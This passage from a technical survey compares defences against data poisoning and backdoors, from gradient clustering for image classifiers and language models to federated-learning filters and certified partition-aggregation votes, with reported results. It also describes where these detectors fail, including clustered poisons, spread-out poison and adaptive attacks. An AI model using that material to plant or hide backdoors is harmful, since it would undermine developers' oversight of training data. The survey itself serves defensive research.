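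Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter with 4,137 training emails. With 1% poison, the worst of 96 attacks raised the error from 3% to 7.34% when Sever was used. Under six alternative defenses, including filters based only on a gradient's length, the error ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. At 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.53% because the model initially classified some of the poisoned emails correctly. Their gradients were zero, so Sever couldn't detect them until it had removed other poisoned emails and the model began to misclassify them. A third round of removal reduced the error on the six problem attacks to 7.4% or less.

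These tests used linear models. A large neural network can fit nearly every training example, including the poisoned ones, which leaves all the gradients close to zero and little to compare. A backdoor makes this worse because it barely disturbs the model's fit to the clean data. Gradient methods for neural networks therefore usually measure gradients before or during training, or use a gradient that doesn't vanish when the model fits the data.

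Influence estimates use the same gradients but start from a behaviour the defender chooses. If g_test is the gradient of a test example, a training example's score is g_testᵀH⁻¹g, where g is its gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The score estimates how the loss on the test example would change if the training example had more weight. H is too large to use for a language model, so the simpler method TracIn omits it and takes the dot product of the two gradients. Using a similar approach, Reddy and colleagues compressed the gradients of 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, then removed the fifth of the examples that aligned best with unsafe answers. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) averages influence over 1,000 clean documents to shortlist poisons in training data for text summarisers, on the reasoning that a poison needs unusually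 large parameter updates to plant its bias. Sever needs no test examples because it takes its direction from the training data.

### EPIC: removing isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a defense against targeted attacks on neural networks. The most direct way to make a network mislabel a target image would be to train it on that image with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't insert that example, so the average gradient of the poisons must stay close to the gradient the example would have had.

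The attacker can alter each picture only slightly, and for most pictures that can't change the gradient enough. Yang and colleagues call a poison effective if the attack depends on it. They searched combinations of 500 poisons for the smallest set that still made the attack work. When the network trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons were effective. In transfer learning, where the defender keeps a ready-made network and trains only its last layer, the figure was about 90%, because the poisons then have far fewer gradient entries to match. Both figures are estimates, because 500 poisons have too many combinations to test them all.

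The gradients of effective poisons also become isolated. Each poison starts as a different image, and during training its gradient moves away from its own class and towards the target's. Along the way, its gradient is unlike those of other images in its class or of the other effective poisons. Yang and colleagues saw this within a few epochs (passes through the data), before the attack had taken effect. EPIC uses this isolation as follows.

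1. Train the network on all the data for a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For every example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input. This costs little more than computing the loss, and it captures most of the variation in the full gradients.
3. In each class, choose a set of medoids. These are actual examples, picked to make the total distance from every gradient to its nearest medoid as small as possible. Across all classes they make up 10% to 30% of the data. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so a greedy algorithm adds one medoid at a time.
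4. Assign each example to the nearest medoid in its class, and remove any medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train on the remaining data for a few more epochs and return to step 2, since the gradients will have changed.

Suppose a class has six examples with two-entry gradients, and EPIC chooses two medoids.

| Example | Gradient | Distance to B | Distance to F |
|---|---|---|---|
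| A | (0, 2) | 1 | 10.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0 | 10 |
| C | (2, 2) | 1 | 9.4 |
| D | (1, 1) | 1 | 10.8 |
| E | (1, 3) | 1 | 9.2 |
| F | (7, 10) | 10 | 0 |

The best single medoid is B, with a total distance of 14. Adding F as a second medoid reduces the total to 4, while the next best choice, E, would reduce it only to 12.2. A, C, D and E are all closer to B than to F, which leaves F alone in its cluster, so EPIC removes it.

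If EPIC then chooses two medoids from the remaining five examples, it picks B and any one of the others. No other example belongs to the second medoid's group, so EPIC removes that medoid too, although nothing is wrong with it. The defender fixes the number of medoids in advance, so even a compact, clean class can lose examples in every round. EPIC can also miss a poison. If another poison had been right beside F, it would have belonged to F's group and both would have stayed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about EPIC would want clusters of effective poisons. They expect these to be prohibitively hard to make by the most direct method, and leave another method to future work.

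Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1% of the images poisoned.

| Attack | Training | Attack success without / with EPIC | Accuracy without / with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% / 1% | 94.95% / 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor) | From scratch | 78.54% / 11.55% | 94.42% / 88.28% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86% / 1% | 94.69% / 94.80% |
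| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% / 0% | 94.68% / 94.81% |

The protection lowered accuracy by five or six points when the network was trained from scratch, but did not lower it when only the last layer was trained. Removing images reduces accuracy more when the network is still learning its representations. The number of medoids controls the trade-off between protection and accuracy. In a separate comparison on gradient matching, using 10% of the data as medoids left an attack success rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 92.5%. Using 30% lowered the success rate to 0.7% and the accuracy to 87.1%. The spectral check left a success rate of 10% and an accuracy of 93.0%.

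If only 8% of the poisons matter, a defence can work with very low recall as long as it catches the right ones. This may be why the attack mostly failed in Han and colleagues' test even though EPIC left most of the poisons in.

### Angles between activation gradients

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that if a backdoored network maps the poisoned and genuine images of a class to similar activations, it must reach them from different directions. They looked for those directions in the activation gradient. Unlike the per-example gradient used so far, it measures how the network's score for an example's label would change if a layer's activations changed, with the parameters held fixed. It uses the label's raw score instead of the loss, so it doesn't vanish when the network fits the example perfectly.

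The defender trains a network on the suspect data and needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean. Within each class, the defender measures the angle between each example's activation gradient and that of the clean reference, then takes the example at the widest angle as a second reference. The defender then compares the cosines of each example's angles to the two references. (The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and falls as they diverge.) In a clean class, the gradients all point in much the same direction, so an example might have cosines of 0.98 and 0.95, a difference of 0.03. In a poisoned class, a clean example might have cosines of 0.98 and 0.10, a difference of 0.88. The root mean square of these differences measures how dispersed the class is, and a class whose dispersion is far above the median is the suspected target.

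Inside that class, each example gets a closeness score:

s = (1 − c_far) / ((1 − c_far) + (1 − c_clean))

Here c_clean and c_far are the example's cosines with the clean reference and the far one. An example with c_clean = 0.9 and c_far = 0.1 scores 0.9, while one with c_clean = 0.1 and c_far = 0.98 scores about 0.02. The method removes the second because its score is below the cut-off of 0.05. It then repeatedly recomputes the scores and removes more examples until the class is empty. Finally, it finds the round at which the distribution of scores had settled and keeps only the removals up to that point.

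Yuan and colleagues used ten clean images per class and poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5% for clean-label attacks. Average recall was 96.66% over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 99.92% over eight on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with false-positive rates below 0.2%. Recall was still 88% on the hardest CIFAR-10 attack, which gives every image its own trigger. Activation clustering found no poisons in ten of the 12 CIFAR-10 tests. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the high poisoning rate caused this failure, which would fit Tamang's result at the same rate.

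They also tested the method against attackers who knew about it. In one test, the poisons stayed closer to clean images of the target class, which made the class less dispersed. The standard method then found none of them, even in a version of the attack that worked 88% of the time. Averaging over 200 far references instead of one restored recall to over 99%, both in that version and in a weaker one that worked 51% of the time. In the weaker version, however, the false-positive rate rose to 11%. In the other test, extra mislabelled images in the target class made little difference to recall.

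### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients of a language model

An image classifier sorts its training data into classes, which a poison check can compare. A language model that answers open questions has no such classes and outputs a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapts gradient clustering to these models with a method called GraCeFul, which computes the gradients before fine-tuning begins, while the poisoned answers are still new to the model.

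For each training example, GraCeFul computes the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, the main test model, this gradient is a table of 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, rewrites the table as a sum of wave patterns, and GraCeFul keeps only the 1/64 of them that vary most slowly. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, then reduces the remaining roughly two million numbers to 32. Finally, hierarchical clustering joins examples whose gradients point in similar directions until two groups are left, and GraCeFul discards the smaller one.

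The transform rests on earlier findings that, in the low frequencies, networks learn a backdoor faster than ordinary behaviour. A backdoor is simpler to learn because it maps many different inputs to one output, while ordinary behaviour requires a separate answer for each question. But the table's rows follow the order of tokens in the vocabulary, so it isn't obvious what a low-frequency pattern across them represents. The main evidence for the transform is that, in plots of one question-answering dataset, the transformed gradients separated poisoned and clean examples better than the model's last hidden activations did.

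The layer the gradients came from mattered more than the clustering algorithm. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time with gradients from the first attention layer. K-means and spectral clustering both removed the backdoors as completely as hierarchical clustering did.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul against three attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. After filtering, the attack success rate was 0% in all 12 cases. Recall was at least 98.4% on three datasets but only 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA, where GraCeFul missed about one poisoned example in eight. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 93% to 94% on WebQA. This implies a precision of essentially 100%, so GraCeFul discarded almost no clean data there.

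On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for undefended fine-tuning. The defender needs access to the model's parameters, and storing a gradient for every example takes up a lot of memory. Averaging the gradients over a shard would use less memory but dilute the effect of any one poisoned example.

### GradSentry: scoring each gradient by its entropy

GraCeFul always splits the data into two groups and discards the smaller one. If more than half the data is poisoned, it discards the clean group, and if nothing is poisoned, it still discards some clean data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring each example independently.

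GradSentry also starts from the output layer's gradient, but keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns without transforming them. It then computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1. The score is the normalised spectral entropy of these k = 16 shares:

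H̄ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all k directions. Two examples with k = 4 show the range.

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy before normalising | H̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.12 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.280 | 0.92 |

GradSentry treats high entropy as a sign of poison. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must preserve the normal answer and also teach the response to the trigger, so its gradient spreads over more directions. GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of entropy scores and sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses a cut-off of 0.7. Scoring takes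 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with seven billion parameters.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets as GraCeFul, with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each, 10% of them poisoned. Three of the attacks inserted trigger words or sentences, and the fourth rewrote the input in a biblical style. In all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, GradSentry had 100% recall and the attack success rate after filtering was 0%. F1 was 97% to 99.9% on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on WebQA, which implies that 42% to 46% of the WebQA examples it removed were clean. Recall also stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. With more than half the data poisoned, F1 averaged 98.8% for GradSentry and 50% or less for GraCeFul and for CUBE, an older method that clusters hidden activations.

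Zhao and colleagues also ran the three filters on data with no poison. The table shows the share of examples each filter kept.

| Dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89.36% | 52.46% | 79.45% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.94% | 95.70% | 66.16% |
| CoQA | 99.94% | 77.64% | 56.76% |
| Natural Questions | 99.42% | 91.66% | 91.16% |
| Average | 97.17% | 79.37% | 73.38% |

GraCeFul discarded almost no clean examples from the poisoned WebQA data, but nearly half of the examples in the clean version. The two clusters separated poisoned from clean examples when poison was present, but otherwise they split the clean questions along some natural difference, and GraCeFul discarded the smaller cluster. This is a serious weakness because a defender usually doesn't know whether the data contains poison. GradSentry's fallback cut-off of 0.7 may not suit every model. The best cut-off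 was about 0.7 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often 0.8 or more for Vicuna and Pythia, so a fixed 0.7 could discard more clean data with those two models.

In every attack in the GradSentry tests, the poisoned answers ended with the same phrase, which told the user to click on a malicious link. The GraCeFul tests used that ending too, and the two papers share two authors and much of their experimental design. A backdoor with varied outputs, or one that changed only a word or two, might leave a fainter trace in the gradients.

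The fixed ending also allows a simpler explanation of the high entropy. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict, and each term adds at most one non-zero singular value. If training counts only the answer's tokens, the entropy score of a two-token answer can't exceed log 2 / log 16 = 0.25, regardless of its content. The malicious phrase makes every poisoned answer several tokens longer, which raises this limit. Part of the gap between clean and poisoned examples may therefore reflect the length of the answer. None of these attacks changed an answer without lengthening it, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

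Only Zhao and colleagues have tested the method against an adaptive attacker. They added ordinary text around the trigger and the malicious phrase to dilute the unusual part of the gradient, but recall stayed at 100% on all four datasets. This attack lowered the entropy only indirectly and kept the same ending. They say their evaluation is not exhaustive, and they have not tested poison designed specifically to lower its entropy score.

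## Can a whole shard or contributor be checked at once?

GraCeFul and GradSentry compute a separate gradient for every training example. A defender can avoid most of that work by computing one average gradient per shard and comparing the shards. With ten million examples in 1,000 shards, the defender compares 1,000 gradients instead of ten million. The defender has no other choice when a contributor trains on private data and shares only the result. However, averaging hides the effect of a few examples.

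### How averaging dilutes poison

Consider the gradients along a single direction, the one in which the poisons push. Suppose that clean gradients vary along it with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average poison lies δ further along it than the average clean example. If a fraction f of a shard's n examples are poisons, the shard's average moves by fδ. The averages of clean shards also differ by chance, with a standard error of σ/√n. The poisoned shard therefore stands out by z standard errors only if

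fδ > zσ/√n, or f > zσ/(δ√n)

With n = 10,000, δ = σ and z = 3, f must exceed 3/100, or 3%. The threshold depends on the size of the shard:

| Examples in the shard | Share that must be poison | Number of poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

Averaging can also help the defender. A poisoned example only one standard deviation from the clean average would never stand out alone, but 30 of them in a shard of 100 move the shard's average enough to stand out. A shard check therefore works best against an attacker who controls a whole shard and fills much of it with poison.

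Checking a whole shard at once works badly against poison that is spread out. Suppose 250 poisoned examples, a number that has been enough to backdoor language models in experiments, land at random among 1,000 shards of 10,000 examples. A given shard has about a 78% chance of receiving none, or (999/1,000)^250, a 19% chance of receiving exactly one, and under a 3% chance of receiving more. A single poisoned example with δ = σ moves its shard's average by a hundredth of a standard error. To reach the threshold alone, its gradient would have to be 300 standard deviations from the mean. Even if all 250 were in the same shard, they would move its average by only 2.5 standard errors, and about six of 1,000 clean shards would be at least that far from the mean in the same direction by chance.

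These figures assume that the defender knows which direction to examine. If the defender instead measures total distance across d equally noisy directions, the measurement includes the chance variation in all of them, and the threshold rises to roughly √(z√(2d)) × σ/(δ√n). With 10,000 directions, the 3% threshold becomes about 21%.

### Comparing contributors in federated learning

In federated learning, each contributor, such as a hospital or a phone, holds a shard of training data that nobody else sees. A server sends the current model to contributors, and each trains it on its own shard and returns the updated parameters or a gradient. The server averages these updates into a new model and starts the next round. A malicious contributor can poison its shard or tamper with its update directly, and the server can inspect only the updates.

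*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to compare contributors' updates. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to most of the others, and a variant averages several such updates. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. FoolsGold uses the angles between updates to filter out contributors whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that attackers working together behave alike. Krum could therefore select an update from a tight group of attackers, which is the kind of group FoolsGold is meant to filter out.

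All these rules have trouble when honest contributors hold different kinds of data. In the two-parameter film-review model at weights (1, 0), most contributors hold reviews that never mention Bond, and their average update is (0.24, 0). One honest contributor runs a Bond fan site where every review is warm and names him once, so the fan's update is (0.24, 0.12). An attacker submits four-fifths ordinary reviews and one-fifth lukewarm, clean-label Bond reviews, which gives (0.19, 0.10). The attacker's update is 0.11 from the average and the fan's is 0.12, so any distance cut-off that excludes the attacker also excludes the fan.

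More data per contributor doesn't solve this. If the true averages of honest contributors differ with a standard deviation of τ, their measured averages differ with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²/n), and only the second term shrinks as n grows. If τ is a tenth of σ, the 3% threshold in the earlier example rises to 30%.

### GShield's model of honest updates

GShield tries to learn how much honest contributors normally differ before it judges anyone.

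1. In each of the first few rounds, the "safe rounds", the server takes the last-layer gradient from every participating contributor and measures the angles between them.
2. K-means divides the contributors into two clusters, and the server treats the larger, denser one as honest.
3. The server records the mean μ and standard deviation s of the similarity scores in that cluster, averages them over the safe rounds, and fits a bell curve to them.
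4. In later rounds, it computes |similarity − μ|/s for each contributor and leaves out any whose result is above a cut-off.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues assume that no attacker is present during the safe rounds. The server still discards the smaller cluster in those rounds, so under that assumption it excludes only honest contributors with unusual or low-quality data. An attacker who did take part early could shape the baseline.

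The tests used 50 contributors with different mixes of classes, and half of them took part in each round. After the safe rounds, 5% to 25% of the contributors turned malicious and relabelled all their examples of one class as another. On a ten-class dataset, the relabelled examples make up about a tenth of a typical malicious contributor's data, a far higher proportion than 250 poisons among ten million examples. The table shows how often the final model still classified the attacked class correctly, with 25% malicious contributors and five safe rounds. The first two datasets are records of network traffic and the others are small images. FLAME is an earlier defence against federated backdoors.

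| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 54.0% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST digits | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

An overall score would have hidden much of the damage. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the model protected by Krum misclassified nearly half of the attacked class but still had an F1 score of 0.975 across all classes, compared with 0.981 for GShield.

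GShield's lead is large in places, but the comparison is noisy. On CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, the trimmed mean classified 15% of the attacked class correctly with 5% malicious contributors and 76% with 10%, although more attackers should have done more harm. The figures also measure the finished model, not how many attackers GShield caught or how many honest contributors it rejected. Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested only label-flipping and left backdoors, colluding attackers and adaptive attackers to future work.

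### Asking contributors to scan their own data

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilution problem by having each contributor run two per-example checks, the spectral check and activation clustering, on its own data. Each contributor then trains a small generator to imitate the examples it flags. The server combines the generators and uses them to produce examples that resemble the trigger. Once the model is trained, the server teaches it to give no preferred answer to those examples while keeping its answers on a small clean set.

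On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, this cut the attack success rate to as little as 3.88% when up to 40% of contributors were malicious, and accuracy stayed above 91%. However, Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious contributors poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the step where they report on their own poisons. They also cite a defence that inspects gradients on the server and raised false alarms in up to 51.5% of cases when its reference dataset was small.

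### Voting instead of detecting

A defender can also limit the influence of any one shard without trying to identify the poisoned ones. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k partitions, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every test input. This limits the effect of poisoning because adding or deleting one example changes only one partition, and so at most one vote.

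This works only if adding an example can't move others to different partitions, so DPA assigns each example using a number computed from that example alone. A rule such as "the first thousand examples go in partition 1" would fail, because one insertion at the start would shift every example after it. For photographs, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. They also sorted each partition and fixed the random seeds, so that the same partition always produces the same model.

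Suppose that 50 models vote on a picture: 30 for cat, 12 for dog and 8 for other classes. In the worst case, every poison lands in a different partition and turns a vote for cat into a vote for dog, which reduces cat's lead by two. After nine such changes the vote is 21 to 21. Ties go to the class listed first, so if cat comes before dog in the list, cat still wins. A tenth change makes it 20 to 22. The certificate for this picture is therefore nine: no nine insertions or deletions, however clever, can change the answer. In general it is

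ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If dog came first in the list, ρ would be 8. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in another partition. A certificate of nine thus covers only four altered examples.

The defender doesn't need clean data to calculate ρ. The guarantee is symmetric, so if an attacker made at most nine changes to produce the present dataset, the clean original would have given the same answer. This limits the poison's influence but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against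 Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes that condition by combining DPA with random noise added to the test input, which certifies against limited changes to the training data and the input together.

### What the vote costs

The certificate can't exceed about k/2, so stronger guarantees need more partitions, which leave each model with less data. In the table, the median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

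| Dataset | Partitions | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 or 50 examples, so the vote tolerates hundreds of poisons. On CIFAR-10, where an undefended network reaches about 95% accuracy, using even 50 partitions lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. With 1,000 partitions, the vote classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly, so there is no median number of tolerated poisons to report. A guarantee against 250 poisons would need at least 500 partitions and nearly unanimous votes.

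*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) traces this loss of accuracy to DPA's assumption that, in clean data, features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain useful features that occur in only a few examples. If 20 photographs out of 50,000 show a rare breed of dog, at most 20 of 1,000 models are trained on any of them, and the other models outvote those 20, just as they would outvote a few poisoned models.

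*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a model needs at least m clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/m poisons in a training set of N examples. DPA comes within a constant factor of this conjectured limit if it uses the most data-efficient learning method available. If the conjecture holds, the way to get a stronger certificate is to develop learning methods that need fewer examples.

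Levine and Feizi considered attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset, and only the labels need partitioning. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the median certificate rose to 392 changed labels, with 89.0% accuracy.

### Stronger certificates

Some later methods get stronger guarantees from the same partitions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the example above, if six of the eight stray votes went to cat, its lead would grow from 18 to 22 and the certificate could rise from 9 to 11. An attacker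 can interfere in either round, so the final certificate is the lowest over all the ways to do so. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, a version of Run-Off Election with 16 models per partition guaranteed correct answers for 52.7% of test images against ten changes and 27.5% against 20, compared with 48.9% and 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models.

These methods all assume that one poison is enough to overturn a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. If an attacker must overturn ten models and each takes at least five changes, the attack needs at least 50 changes, not ten. With one kind of model on CIFAR-10, the method certified a median of 219 changed labels using ten partitions and 173 using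 1,000. Both figures are below Levine and Feizi's 392, but that came from different models, so the comparison between partition counts is more informative. A single unpartitioned network still had some certified test images at 1,000 changed labels (2% of the total), while Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and covers only changes to labels.

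Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, also certify a single model. They follow training step by step and compute a region that must contain the final parameters, whatever poison the attacker chose within the permitted limits. This avoids training many models, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that such bounds can become too loose to be useful within a few training steps, especially with many classes. Partitioning can also fail. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that in network data, such as papers linked by citations, labels and links were too sparse for more than about ten partitions when an attacker could change both. The resulting guarantees were hardly usable against even one change.

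*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the largest certificate for a language model. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of a model choosing which software tool to call into 500 shards of 100, fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each shard, and had the copies vote. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to turn the chosen call into a different valid one, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can guarantee. An answer that is hard to change can still be wrong, and the vote picked the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

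Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one token affects everything after it. In a test on preference data with 20 shards, the plain DPA vote guaranteed about the first six tokens against one poisoned example, but on average less than one token against nine. In practice the vote did better than its guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 votes can certify against, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models, but less than 6% of the time against the vote in every test.

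A shard of 100 examples was enough because each copy of the model had already learned language from its pretraining data. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples. Poison in the pretraining data would affect all 500 copies. To extend the guarantee to that data, a developer would have to pretrain 500 separate models, each on a five-hundredth of the text.

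## How accurate are the checks when tested side by side?

Most results so far come from each check's designers, who chose their own attacks, networks and poisoning rates. Han and colleagues instead ran several checks on the same poisoned data, using seven clean-label attacks. Feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching each aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image, and the other four plant backdoors. Han and colleagues designed one of the methods, SAGE, so the comparison isn't neutral. But it also reports how many poisons four of the methods found and how much data they discarded, which attack success rates alone don't show.

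### SAGE: a vote among 22 verified examples

SAGE relies on a few examples from the suspect dataset that an expert has verified. The CIFAR-10 tests used 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A classifier trained on so few examples would memorise them, so SAGE compares images with them instead.

1. Train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images with the same label get similar representations.
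2. Compute the cosine similarity sⱼ between a suspect image and each verified image j.
3. Give each verified image the weight e^(τsⱼ), where τ is a number learned in step 1. A larger τ gives the most similar images more of the vote.
4. Divide the total weight of the verified poisons by the total weight of all 22 images, and remove the suspect image if the result is at least 0.5.

The 20 clean examples outnumber the two poisons ten to one, so an image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE removes an image that is equally similar to every clean example only if its similarity to the two poisons is higher by at least (ln 10)/τ. The appendix gives τ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings, which would make this margin either 0.18 or 0.66.

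The table shows three of the ten tests against targeted attacks. In the bullseye polytope test on CIFAR-10, the defender trained only the last part of a pretrained network. In the other two, the defender trained the network from scratch. Each attack success rate comes from 20 trials, so a rate of 5% means one attack succeeded.

| Test | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Poisons found | Images discarded |
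|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 94.6% | – | – |
| | SAGE | 0% | 93.8% | 496 of 500 | 832 |
| | Deep k-NN | 0% | 93.9% | 176 | 363 |
| | EPIC | 15% | 94.6% | 481 | 9,237 |
| | Meta-Sift | 35% | 92.4% | 84 | 1,000 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 94.9% | – | – |
| | SAGE | at most 5% | 90.3% | 496 of 500 | 827 |
| | Deep k-NN | 5% | 89.9% | 56 | 242 |
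| | EPIC | 5% | 88.1% | 57 | 20,002 |
| | Meta-Sift | 60% | 88.4% | 59 | 1,000 |
| Bullseye polytope, Tiny ImageNet | None | 30% | 61.5% | – | – |
| | SAGE | 10% | 61.7% | 126 of 250 | 187 |
| | Deep k-NN | 20% | 55.8% | 78 | 220 |
| | EPIC | 30% | 55.7% | 87 | 40,036 |
| | Meta-Sift | 50% | 58.7% | 3 | 1,000 |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons on CIFAR-10 but only half on Tiny ImageNet. The test is unfair to Meta-Sift, a tool for picking out a small set of clean examples. Han and colleagues instead used it to discard the 1,000 images it ranked as least likely to be clean.

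The backdoors were harder to remove. The next table gives the attack success rate after each defence. Confusion Training, an older method, trains a network on the suspect data and deliberately mislabelled clean examples, so that the network has difficulty fitting anything except the poisoned examples.

| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
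| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% |

SAGE did best of these on the three Wicked attacks, but nearly half the attempts with Wicked-Blended still succeeded. Its performance also depends on how the defender chooses the verified examples. When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE needed about five verified poisons instead of two to reach similar recall, and it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

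SAGE also assumes that the unverified poisons resemble the verified ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with more varied poisons would challenge this assumption, but they did not test one. They also did not test what happens if the expert wrongly marks a poison as clean, and they tried SAGE only on ordinary photographs.

### Why did EPIC work while missing most of the poisons?

EPIC's results against the gradient matching attack are hard to explain. In these tests it discarded about 40% of the training images but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding as many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. EPIC therefore raised the poisoned share of the remaining data from 1% to about 1.5%, yet the attack success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%.

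A possible explanation is that only about 8% of the poisons in this attack, or 40 of the 500, are effective, as Yang and colleagues estimate. The ineffective ones have similar gradients and form large clusters, so EPIC keeps them. EPIC could then find fewer poisons than random deletion would and still remove all 40 effective ones. But Han and colleagues did not measure which poisons were effective. If the 57 poisons EPIC found in the strongest version of the attack were a random selection, they would include only about five of the 40.

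Results from the other checks partly support this explanation. Against that version of the attack, Deep k-NN, EPIC and Meta-Sift each found 56 to 59 poisons. The attack then succeeded in 1 of 20 trials with Deep k-NN or EPIC, but in 12 of 20 with Meta-Sift. This suggests that it matters which poisons a check removes. However, Deep k-NN found only 19 poisons in the weakest version, fewer than half of the supposed 40, and attack success still fell from 75% to 10%.

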